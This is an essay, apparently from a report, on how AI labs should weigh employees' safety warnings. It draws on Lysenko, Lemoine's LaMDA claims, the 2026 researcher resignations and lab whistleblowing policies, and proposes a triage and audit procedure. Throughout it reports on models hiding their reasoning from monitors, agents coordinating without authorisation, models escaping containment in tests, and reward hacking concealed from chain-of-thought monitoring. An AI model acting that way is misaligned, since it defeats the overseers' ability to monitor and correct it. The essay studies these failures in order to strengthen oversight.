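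The Soviet Union badly needed grain after the state forced peasants onto collective farms. Plant breeders usually needed about ten years to produce a new variety, and Lysenko promised one in less than three. Much of his evidence came from questionnaires filled in by collective farms, whose managers had every reason to report success. In the mid-1930s, the plant breeder Pyotr Konstantinov and two colleagues reported hardly any gain from vernalisation in trials at dozens of sites over several years. Lysenko responded by threatening that people who clung to such data would be swept away along with the data.

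Lysenko could say this because he had Stalin's support. Stalin had publicly applauded one of his speeches in 1935, and Lysenko became head of the Soviet academy of agricultural sciences in 1938. The police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. In August 1948 Lysenko told a meeting of the academy that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. Some geneticists recanted at the meeting. Universities dismissed many others and stopped teaching genetics. Lysenko kept much of his influence until Nikita Khrushchev, who also supported him, fell from power in 1964.

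Stalin's support for Lysenko made other biologists' opinions useless as evidence, even though it gave Lysenko no better data. If a biologist will endorse a theory whether or not the experiments support it, the endorsement is not evidence that the theory is true. After 1948, even asking a hundred Soviet biologists about heredity would have provided almost no evidence about how it works in plants.

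An executive who has publicly adopted an employee's theory can make others reluctant to test it, even though no AI lab has anything like Stalin's power over critics. Support from a powerful researcher can have the same effect. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that a small group of elite researchers has extraordinary influence inside OpenAI and other leading companies, and that some of them are among the best-paid scientists in the world. Companies can't easily replace such people. Their support may get a valid warning heard sooner, but a junior colleague may hesitate to report that ten reruns failed to show what a famous researcher saw. It would help to collect results before the famous researcher has spoken, or without names attached.

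### Punishment that makes a dissenter look right

Wakefield left the Royal Free in 2001 and said the medical school had asked him to go because his results were unpopular. In May 2010 the General Medical Council struck him off the medical register. Many of his supporters took this as a sign that he had found something the authorities wanted to hide. He moved to the United States and in 2016 directed *Vaxxed*, a film about an alleged cover-up by American health officials.

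By Bayes' rule, punishment is evidence that a warning is valid only if organisations punish people with valid warnings more often than people with mistaken ones. Suppose a lab dismisses 30 per cent of the employees whose valid concerns embarrass it and 20 per cent of those whose mistaken concerns do. Learning of a dismissal then multiplies the odds that the concern is valid by 1.5, which raises a 5 per cent chance to about 7 per cent. If the lab dismisses both groups at the same rate, a dismissal is no evidence about the model, although it may be important evidence about the lab. Stories about scientists who suffered for being right make it tempting to treat punishment as a sign that a warning is valid without comparing these rates.

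A dismissal also makes a mistaken warning harder to correct. The employee loses access to the transcripts, so she can't strengthen her case or discover that she was wrong. Her former colleagues become wary of discussing the subject, and everyone else argues about how the company treated her. This happened after OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026, even though neither side says the dispute is about whether a particular model is dangerous.

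A lab that has to discipline someone for a real breach of its rules can limit this effect by continuing to investigate her concern and telling her the result. Otherwise outsiders will reasonably wonder whether the lab disciplined her to end discussion of the concern.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, told *The Washington Post* that the company's unreleased chatbot LaMDA was sentient, meaning it had feelings and experiences. He had begun talking to it the previous autumn to test it for discriminatory or hateful language, and in April he had sent Google executives a document about its sentience.

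Lemoine's main evidence was a long interview in which LaMDA called itself a person, described feeling happy and sad, and compared being switched off to death. He and a colleague had assembled the interview from several sessions and edited their questions for readability, but not the answers. At one point, they told LaMDA they assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked whether this was true.

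The answers were weak evidence because LaMDA had been trained on a huge amount of human writing, including many conversations about feelings and stories about conscious machines. A chatbot trained this way would probably give such answers whether or not it felt anything. The writer Janelle Shane showed this soon afterwards by asking another language model, GPT-3, what it was like to be a squirrel. GPT-3 replied that it was very exciting and described running around and eating nuts.

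LaMDA's answers also depended on who was asking. When the *Post*'s reporter, Nitasha Tiku, asked whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine told her that LaMDA was being the kind of chatbot she wanted. That could be true, but the interview can't count against LaMDA's personhood if any "no" is put down to politeness while a "yes" is accepted as evidence. Lemoine also said he believed LaMDA was a person because of his religious convictions, so a test might not have changed his mind.

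Two senior Google employees, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Jen Gennai, had looked into Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient and rejected it. Google said that ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns and told him there was no evidence for the claim and "lots of evidence against it". It put him on paid leave in June for breaking its confidentiality rules. Among other things, he had tried to find LaMDA a lawyer. In July it dismissed him, citing persistent violations of its employment and data security policies, and called his claims "wholly unfounded".

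Several things gave force to Lemoine's weak claim that LaMDA was sentient. He had selected and edited the conversations, and the story spread worldwide within days. Outsiders couldn't question LaMDA, and his suspension became part of the story. Google said that LaMDA had been through 11 distinct reviews, but those covered the system in general. The company never published how its reviewers had examined the sentience claim, so people who distrusted Google had little reason to accept the result.

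Lemoine seems to have been sincere, and he gave his colleagues reasons they could examine, so his concern was probably legitimate by the standard used here. He may also have broken rules that a company is entitled to enforce, but neither point is evidence of whether LaMDA felt anything.

### The open question about AI sentience

Lemoine's evidence was weak, but that doesn't rule out sentience in AI systems. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and other researchers listed 14 properties that leading scientific theories associate with consciousness, such as broadcasting information widely within a system. They judged that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with these properties. The philosopher David Chalmers thought there was a below 10 per cent chance that the language models of that time were conscious, and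 a considerably higher chance for later systems.

Another philosopher, Jonathan Birch, describes a "gaming problem" with looking for sentience in behaviour. A model trained on human writing can reproduce the signs that people use to recognise feelings in each other, whether or not it has those feelings. This undermines a model's denials of sentience as well as its claims to it, since a company can train a model to give either. Google's phrase "lots of evidence against it" was therefore also stronger than the science supported, even if the company's conclusion was probably right.

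An employee who raises the same concern about a model today deserves separate answers to the two questions. A reviewer can say that a transcript adds almost no evidence of sentience, because the model would probably have produced it whether or not it was sentient. The reviewer can then say how likely they think sentience is on other grounds, and whether any inexpensive precaution is worth taking.

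### Can anyone define harmful dissent?

A lab might want a rule for recognising damaging mistaken warnings early. In 2015, the philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed criteria for identifying harmful dissent in science, with campaigns against climate science in mind. They argued that such dissent can slow research because scientists have to keep answering the same objections and may avoid or soften some findings for fear of attack.

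Biddle and Leuschner argued that dissent from an accepted hypothesis harms knowledge if it meets four conditions. Two of the conditions use a distinction between producer risk, the risk of restricting a harmless product, and public risk, the risk of allowing a dangerous one. The table applies the conditions to climate denial and to two cases they did not have in mind.

| Condition | Industry-backed climate denial | The MMR claim | The engineer's warning |
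|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rejecting the accepted view would probably have severe consequences | Yes | Yes, because measles returns | Usually not, because the main result is a late release |
| The dissenting research breaks established standards | Yes, in the cases they discuss | Yes | Perhaps, since she has 14 transcripts and no blind grading |
| The dissenter avoids producer risk at the public's expense | Yes | No, since Wakefield was attacking a product | No, she does the opposite |
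| The two risks fall largely on different people | Yes | Largely | Largely |

The criteria therefore don't cover the MMR claim, although it did great harm. Biddle and Leuschner can reply that they only described one sufficient set of conditions, which needn't catch every case. The third condition matters most for AI labs. An employee who warns about a model is asking the company to give something up to protect the public, so the criteria would rarely count against her. They could more easily count against a manager who used poor evidence to dispute a well-established hazard.

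In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann object that such criteria also flag good dissent. People disagree about which consequences are severe and how to balance the public's risks against a producer's, partly because their values differ. Scientists also disagree about standards, and a useful critic may break a standard because it needs changing. Barry Marshall's experiment on himself had one subject and no comparison group, and he did not ask an ethics committee first. The OpenAI testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off had no measurements.

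This objection is even stronger inside a company, where managers with a stake in the release would often be the ones applying the criteria. They could sincerely conclude that the engineer's method was substandard and that a delay would be disastrous. De Melo-Martín and Intemann suggest that scientists and policymakers concentrate on earning the public's trust instead of singling out bad dissenters. That advice suits a lab better than a list of criteria, but it doesn't solve the problem that worried Biddle and Leuschner, because somebody still has to answer the same objection repeatedly. A lab can reasonably ask for new evidence before it reopens a question, without calling anyone harmful.

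### The public warnings of 2026

Several AI researchers publicly raised concerns in 2026, and nobody can yet say which of these warnings were valid. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had resigned publicly in February. The later warnings reached far more people.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, before either company had replied to her request for comment. Some sceptics think AI companies promote such fears to make their products seem powerful, and Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt.

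Coxon argued that the companies' safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure, but he did not accuse them of faking it, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also argued that researchers who see the dangers carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not make this decision alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". According to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but then published a plan under which the company would keep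 building.

David Robinson announced his resignation from OpenAI in *The Atlantic* in early October, after three and a half years at the company. He had helped write its Preparedness Framework and had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. According to Reuters' summary of his essay in the Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he argued that OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and then strengthening the safeguards when problems appear is no longer careful enough. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup so that a single human mistake can't cause a disaster (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

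OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It also said it was tightening the security of its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. None of this contradicts Robinson's account of how the company had worked until then. The two sides mainly disagree about whether the changes are enough.

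On November 24, Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most advanced internal models could be released safely. Her sources said the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The article's headline, "models too powerful to ever release", reflected only the most pessimistic of these views.

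OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. In Mills's account, neither spokesperson confirmed or denied that the models hide their reasoning.

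Mills's sources, like the engineer's colleagues, may have only a few independent opinions among them, since many may have read the same internal report. The same caution applies to the 394 OpenAI employees who, according to Korbak and colleagues, signed a petition to slow the development of the most advanced models. Their signatures are good evidence that the worry is widespread inside the company, but much weaker evidence about what any particular model does.

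### Claims that somebody could check

The 2026 warnings mix statements of fact with forecasts and value judgements, and readers who accept one part may accept the rest without noticing. Considering each claim separately helps readers avoid this.

| Claim | Kind of claim | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or write cover stories (Mills's sources) | Fact | Tests with and without an apparent monitor, which outside assessors could repeat |
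| The models are difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests (Mills's sources) | Fact, once someone defines "contain" | The number of escapes, the number of tests and the barriers in place |
| OpenAI failed to stop its models from breaking out during testing (Robinson) | Fact | OpenAI has already confirmed it |
| Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (Hubinger) | Mostly fact | A published plan that outsiders could assess |
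| AI systems will soon be able to hack anything (Coxon) | Forecast | A date and a list of targets |
| The chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is above 10 per cent (Hubinger) | Forecast | No single test, though earlier forecasts about shorter periods could show how reliable a forecaster is |
| Neither company is acting responsibly (Coxon) | Value judgement that depends on facts | Agreement on what a responsible company would do |
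| AI labs should adopt safeguards like those of nuclear plants (Robinson) | Recommendation | A comparison of the costs with the harm the safeguards would prevent |

The first claim, which is the closest to the engineer's, has some support from named sources. Korbak and colleagues mention in their letter that Korbak had worked on finding the root cause of a drop in monitorability in OpenAI's Astra models. That makes it more likely that the models' written reasoning has become less useful to monitors. It doesn't show that the models write cover stories, just as the engineer's 14 omissions don't prove deliberate deception.

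Robinson's main complaint, that OpenAI takes too little care, is partly a value judgement, but much of it could be checked. For each of the 12 launches, OpenAI's records should show how long staff had for safety tests, which tests were unfinished at release, and which objections were still open. If most launches went ahead with important tests incomplete, Robinson would have a strong case. If the tests were nearly always finished and the objections answered, any remaining disagreement would be about how much risk is acceptable.

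The extinction forecast is the hardest to judge by results. A safe outcome would do little to refute it, as with Camarda's warning about the heat shield. Someone who began by thinking the ten-year risk was equally likely to be 10 per cent or 1 per cent would still give the higher figure a probability of about 48 per cent after a safe decade. People who disagree with Hubinger would learn more by arguing with him about the steps behind his estimate, such as whether a model that hides its reasoning in a coding task would also do so when the stakes are higher.

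## A triage procedure worked through, and how to measure its errors

A lab can often find out whether one of its own models hides its reasoning, though it can't check a forecast about the next decade. To find out in ten days, staff need to know beforehand who receives the concern, who can pause the work and who decides. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published answers to some of these questions.

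### What the three labs have published

OpenAI's plans are the most specific about model behaviour. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced an escalation protocol for misalignment, which it is adding to its existing plan for safety incidents. The protocol will set severity levels with a response for each, and name the teams that must take part. It will also specify who may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. OpenAI's examples of behaviour that may call for escalation are trying to bypass a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and bypassing another company's security controls.

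The second example might have changed what happened on June 27, when the on-call staff found agents using an improvised message board and let the test continue. If unauthorised coordination had been a trigger, the staff would have had to escalate whether or not they thought the board was dangerous.

The engineer's finding fits the protocol less well. Leaving a shortcut out of written reasoning is not among the three examples, although the list is not meant to be complete. OpenAI describes most of the protocol in the future tense and has not published the severity levels. It also hasn't said whose view prevails if the safety and research teams disagree, or whether the employee who noticed the problem gets an answer.

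The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades the labs and surveys them about their policies. In the survey published with its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, OpenAI said that the people who handle whistleblowing can investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval. It said they can also consult the company's own AI experts in confidence on technical questions. In a small field, those experts may well be the engineer's colleagues.

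Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three main channels for staff: an emergency system for reporting harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic makes its firmest promises about the anonymous channel. It undertakes to investigate each report promptly, document the findings, and update the board every quarter, including on reports it could not substantiate. The board needs to hear about those reports to notice if managers are dismissing too many.

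These reports can go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who also approves decisions to develop and release models. Staff can choose another executive who does not report to the officer, and a board member receives any complaint about the officer's own conduct. But if nobody has broken a rule, this channel is a poor fit for the engineer's concern, which probably belongs in the forum. Anthropic has not said publicly who is responsible for concerns raised there, what deadline applies or whether anyone must reply. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) notes that Anthropic left other misconduct to policies that were not yet public.

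The engineer might also be able to raise her objection when Anthropic asks staff to look for weaknesses in its draft risk reports. Anthropic passes their feedback to the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, so her objection could reach the board in writing. However, these reports come out only every three to six months.

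Google DeepMind has published the least about what happens to an employee's concern. The governance section of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a single paragraph that mentions "escalation procedures" without describing them. Elsewhere, the company leaves decisions about acceptable risk to an unnamed "appropriate governance function". The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the governance section "thin". Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) says that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, but doesn't explain how an employee's objection would reach that forum.

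Google has whistleblowing policies. It told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that its code of conduct is public and that several internal policies cover whistleblowing (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). In November 2025, a month before Anthropic published its policy, the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Google 4.9 out of 10, OpenAI 4.8 and Anthropic 4.7. These differences are too small to mean much, and Google got only 2 out of 10 for making its policy accessible.

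Google DeepMind's framework is better on the engineer's subject than its governance section suggests. It has a capability level for stealth, at which a model can get around basic oversight. Once a model reaches that level, the company periodically assesses the risk, including the risk from use inside Google, and adds safeguards if it finds the risk unacceptable. The framework's example of a safeguard is chain-of-thought monitoring, which would work badly on a model that hides its reasoning.

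Two later disputes may affect whether Google's staff raise concerns and who listens to them. In August 2026, Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported that Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs. Being separate from the release teams might help the responsibility team judge their work, but only if it keeps its access to the models. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* reports that some researchers are also contesting older contracts that restrict criticism for life, though Google says it does not apply this restriction to former employees.

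| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-defined route for staff | Escalating suspected misalignment | Reporting a breach of the scaling policy | Internal policies, mostly unpublished |
| Who receives the report | Teams that the new protocol will name | The Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive | Not published |
| Who decides on a release | Company leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The Launch Review forum |
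| Main gap for the engineer | No published severity levels or duty to answer her | No published owner or deadline if nobody broke a rule | No published path from an employee to the forum |

Only one company answered the 2026 survey's question about deadlines. It said that it acknowledges reports within 7 days and gives updates within 30, but it did not claim to have a deadline for the final outcome. An acknowledgement on the seventh day would reach the engineer three days before the release.

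### A proposed procedure

The procedure below is a proposal. It borrows from the cases described earlier, including the nuclear regulator's form and NASA's joint statement of agreed facts. None of the three labs has published a procedure with all nine steps, and nobody has tested the combination.

| Step | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intake form | The employee writes down what she saw, in how many attempts, and how she chose her examples. Her explanation goes in a separate box | None |
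| 2. Rating | A duty reviewer reruns a few cases, rates the possible harm and whether the lab could undo its next step, then accepts or dismisses the concern | 1 day |
| 3. Owner | One named person outside the release team takes charge until the case closes | Same day |
| 4. Interim measure | The owner orders the mildest restriction that reduces the reported danger, and sets an end date | Same day |
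| 5. Agreed test | Both sides write down their predictions and what the lab will do after each result | 2 days to agree |
| 6. Independent judge | Someone with no stake in the release reads the results and applies the agreement | 1 day after the results |
| 7. Written answer | The judge tells the employee what they concluded about her observation and her explanation, and what the lab will do | Same day |
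| 8. Appeal | Either side may ask the board's safety committee to look again | 5 days |
| 9. Record | The owner files the predictions, the result and the cost where other teams can search them | On closing |

The reviewer should rate the possible harm as if the claim were true, and separately record how likely it is to be true. People tend to underrate the harm when they find a claim far-fetched. If they also give the claim a low probability, they count the same doubt twice.

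The reversibility rating determines whether the next step has to wait for the test. Publishing a model's weights should wait, but a small trial with customers could go ahead under restrictions.

The owner's job is to keep the case moving, not to decide who is right. Apparently nobody at OpenAI had that job for the sightings before the Hugging Face break-in.

A dismissed concern skips steps 3 to 6, but the reviewer still answers the employee in writing, the employee can appeal, and the lab records the case. The lab needs these records to check later whether its dismissals were right.

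### The same concern, once valid and once mistaken

Ten days before the release, the engineer reports that her model conceals reasoning relevant to safety. The first steps are the same in both versions of the story, because nobody yet knows which one is true.

She fills in the form and attaches her 14 transcripts. The duty reviewer reruns 40 of the 400 tasks and finds one shortcut that the model didn't mention. Finding none would have been only weak evidence against her warning, because if the true rate is 14 in 400, a rerun of 40 tasks has a 24 per cent chance of finding no such shortcuts. The reviewer rates the possible harm as serious, since the monitors depend on the model's written reasoning, and puts the chance that her warning is correct at 10 per cent. The owner then requires a person to approve any change the model makes to the lab's shared code.

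The engineer and a colleague from the release team agree to use the test with two sets of instructions and the limits suggested earlier, 5 and 20 percentage points. They will check the original transcripts first and stop there if fewer than 1 per cent of the 400 tasks contain a real omission.

In the version where she is right, the check confirms all 14 omissions. The lab then runs the tasks 2,000 times under each set of instructions, and the model takes 200 shortcuts under each. It leaves 124 of the 200 (62 per cent) out of its reasoning when told about a monitor, and 58 (29 per cent) when told that nobody is reading. The gap is 33 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 24 to 42.

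On the eighth day the judge finds in her favour. The release manager appeals, arguing that the instructions were artificial, but the committee turns him down because his team had agreed to them. The lab postpones the release by three weeks and adds a monitor that checks the model's actions instead of its words. It has to be careful about retraining, because in 2025 OpenAI found that penalising a model for writing down its plans to cheat could teach it to cheat without writing them down.

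In the version where the engineer is wrong, the owner obtains the model's raw output on the third day. It includes the sentences missing from 13 of the 14 transcripts, which the logging software had dropped when it cut long passages short. The monitors read the raw output, so they had seen the full text. That leaves one real omission in 400 tasks, which is below the agreed 1 per cent, so the test stops. The lab lifts the restriction, repairs the software and releases the model on time. The judge tells the engineer in writing that her concern was reasonable and explains why it was mistaken.

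The losses below are invented figures, in working days. They are based on the assumption that 100 people use the model inside the lab and that each loses about half an hour a day to the restriction.

| Step | If she is right | If she is wrong | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake form | 0.5 | 0.5 | She never files it, or leaves out how many transcripts she searched |
| Rating and short rerun | 1 | 1 | The reviewer dismisses the claim because it sounds far-fetched |
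| Owner | 4 | 2 | The owner lacks the authority to get logs or computing time |
| Interim measure | 48 | 18 | Teams win so many exceptions that little of it is left |
| Agreed test | 12 | 3 | The model doesn't believe the instructions, so both rates look alike |
| Independent judge | 2 | 1 | The judge relies on the release team to explain the results |
| Written answer and record | 0.5 | 0.5 | Nobody searches the record when the next case comes up |
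| Appeal | 2 | 0 | The committee meets after the release |
| **Total** | **70** | **26** | |

The table omits the three-week delay because the delay comes from fixing the model, not from finding out that it needed fixing.

Many mistaken warnings would take more work to check than this one. Suppose all 14 omissions had been real, and the model had then left out 35 per cent of its shortcuts under one set of instructions and 33 per cent under the other. The engineer would have had to drop the word "hides", but only after a full test that took almost as much work as in the first version. The interval around that 2-point gap would run from about −7 to 11, which rules out a gap of 20 but not a slight tendency to hide. The lab would still have to ask whether its monitors were missing too much.

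The worst outcome would be a test that fails to confirm a valid concern, perhaps because the model detected the purpose of the instructions. The lab would then release a model that hides its reasoning, even though complete records would show that the lab had done everything properly.

Putting every concern through all nine steps would be wasteful. Suppose the lab receives 200 concerns a year and the reviewer accepts 46, of which 8 prove valid. If the accepted concerns take as much time as the two versions above, and each of the 154 dismissed concerns takes 2 days, the yearly total is about 1,860 working days. That is roughly eight people's full-time work, which a lab with thousands of employees can spare. Well over half of it is time that other staff lose to interim restrictions, so keeping the restrictions short would save more time than running fewer tests.

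### Finding the missed warnings

The lab in this example can easily count its false alarms. It accepted 46 concerns and confirmed 8, so 38 were mistaken. It has no count of missed warnings, because it never properly tested the 154 concerns it dismissed. As far as its records show, there were 8 valid concerns and it caught all of them.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. If doctors do a biopsy only on patients whose scan looks suspicious, nearly every cancer they confirm will be one the scan picked up, so the scan will seem to miss almost nothing. Doctors can avoid this by also doing the definitive test on some of the patients with clear scans. In 1983 Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a method for correcting the figures when only some patients have had that test.

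A lab can do the same by choosing dismissed concerns at random and testing them as thoroughly as the accepted ones. Suppose it audits 40 of the 154 and finds that 1 was valid:

estimated missed warnings = 154 × 1/40 ≈ 3.9

estimated detection rate = 8 / (8 + 3.9) ≈ 67%

This estimate is very rough because the audit found only one missed warning. The 95 per cent confidence interval for 1 in 40 runs from 0.06 to 13 per cent, or from practically no missed warnings to about 20. The detection rate could therefore be anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent. However, the rate for the year in question can't be above 8 in 9, since the audit has already found one miss. Accounting for there being only 154 dismissed concerns narrows the range to between 31 and 89 per cent, which is still too wide to show whether the lab has a good reviewer or a poor one.

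An audit that found no missed warnings would not have been very reassuring either. The reviewer in the original example missed 2 of 10 valid concerns, a true detection rate of 80 per cent. An audit of 40 would find neither 55 per cent of the time. Managers might then announce that they had found no missed warnings, even though the result would be compatible with as many as 11.

Larger audits help. The table assumes that they keep finding valid concerns at about the same rate, and uses the narrower kind of range.

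| Dismissed concerns audited | Valid ones found | Possible missed warnings | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 1 to 18 | 31% to 89% |
| 80 | 2 | 2 to 10 | 44% to 80% |
| All 154 | 4 | 4 | 67% |

If a thorough test takes 6 working days, auditing all 154 would occupy about four people for a year. A lab could instead combine smaller audits from several years, but the result would average over different models and reviewers. It could also test a larger share of the concerns that the reviewer found hardest to dismiss, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. It should still test some of the others, because otherwise it would be assuming that the reviewer's ranking is right, which the audit should partly be checking.

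The auditors will make mistakes too. If they wrongly call 2 per cent of mistaken concerns valid, an audit of 40 will produce 0.8 false finds on average, almost as many as the one find in the example. Somebody should therefore confirm each find separately. The owner of the audit should also hide which concerns the reviewer dismissed, by mixing in some accepted concerns and removing the original verdicts.

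Even a perfect audit leaves out the concerns that staff never raised. If staff raise only half of their concerns, as in the earlier example, a detection rate of 67 per cent means the lab catches about a third of the hazards that employees have noticed.

### Planted cases and a second detector

A lab can learn more from each case if it already knows whether the concern is valid. It could train a model to have a particular fault, file a realistic concern about it, and see whether the reviewers accept the concern. It could also file concerns about models known not to have the fault, to measure false alarms.

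In a similar exercise in 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had less access to the model and its training data, failed. This suggests that the same reviewers could do well or badly depending on what the lab lets them see.

If reviewers accept 16 of 20 planted valid concerns, the 95 per cent interval for their detection rate runs from about 56 to 94 per cent. That is narrower than the range from the audit of 40, and it takes half as many cases. But people who invent cases tend to choose faults that are already known, and reviewers who suspect a plant may be more careful than usual. Planted cases are good for comparing reviewers or procedures, while the audit is a better guide to how many real warnings the lab misses.

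A second way of detecting the same problems also helps, because it can reveal incidents that human reporting misses. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that an automated monitor reviewing the work of OpenAI's internal coding agents caught every incident that staff had reported, and others that they hadn't.

With two detectors, a lab can estimate how many problems both have missed, using a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose staff report 12 real incidents, the monitor finds 30, and 9 are on both lists. The monitor has found three-quarters of the incidents staff reported. If it also found three-quarters of all incidents, there were about 40. The two lists contain 33 different incidents, so both detectors missed about 7.

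This calculation works only if the staff and the monitor miss different things. If the monitor had found all 12 of the incidents the staff found, as OpenAI's monitor apparently did with the incidents its staff found, the calculation would estimate that both missed none. That estimate would be far too low if the staff and the monitor both rely on the model's written reasoning, because a model that hides its reasoning could fool both.

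None of the three labs has published an estimate of how many valid warnings it misses. AIWI wants companies to track the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, retaliation, and how satisfied the reporters are. These figures would show whether people trust the system but not whether its verdicts are right. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third-party review of whether it followed its procedures, but the review doesn't cover outcomes. In an earlier review of its own compliance, Anthropic found, among other things, that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. A procedural reviewer can easily spot a lapse like that, but could miss a manager's dismissal of a valid warning if it was on time and properly signed.

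### What a person's record is worth

After a few years of keeping records, managers will be tempted to judge new concerns by who raised them. A simple model suggests how much weight that deserves. If 5 per cent of concerns are valid on average, the lab can treat each employee as if she had already raised 20 concerns and been right once, and then add her actual record:

chance that the next concern is valid = (1 + her earlier valid concerns) / (20 + all her earlier concerns)

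The chance falls only from 5 to 4.3 per cent for someone whose first three concerns were all mistaken, but it rises to 17 per cent if all three were right, the same as after one approval from the reviewer in the earlier example. Hardly anyone will have such a record. The starting figure of 20 is a guess about how much employees differ, and a lab that found large differences between people should use a smaller one. But most staff will raise too few concerns for their records to be much evidence either way.

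A person's record in one subject may also be a poor guide to their judgment in another. Linus Pauling won a Nobel Prize in 1954 for his work on chemical bonds and the structure of complex substances. In the 1980s Dan Shechtman reported quasicrystals, solids whose atoms form an orderly pattern that never repeats. Pauling insisted until his death in 1994 that they did not exist, but Shechtman won the chemistry prize for them in 2011. Physicists and chemists who sided with Pauling because of his record would have done better to look at Shechtman's diffraction images.

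Recording the evidence behind each concern is probably more useful than tracking how often each person is right. After a few hundred cases, a lab could check whether concerns that state the number of attempts prove valid more often than those based on a single striking transcript, or whether one kind of test keeps missing the same fault. It could then improve the form and the tests for everyone, including engineers whose past concerns were wrong.
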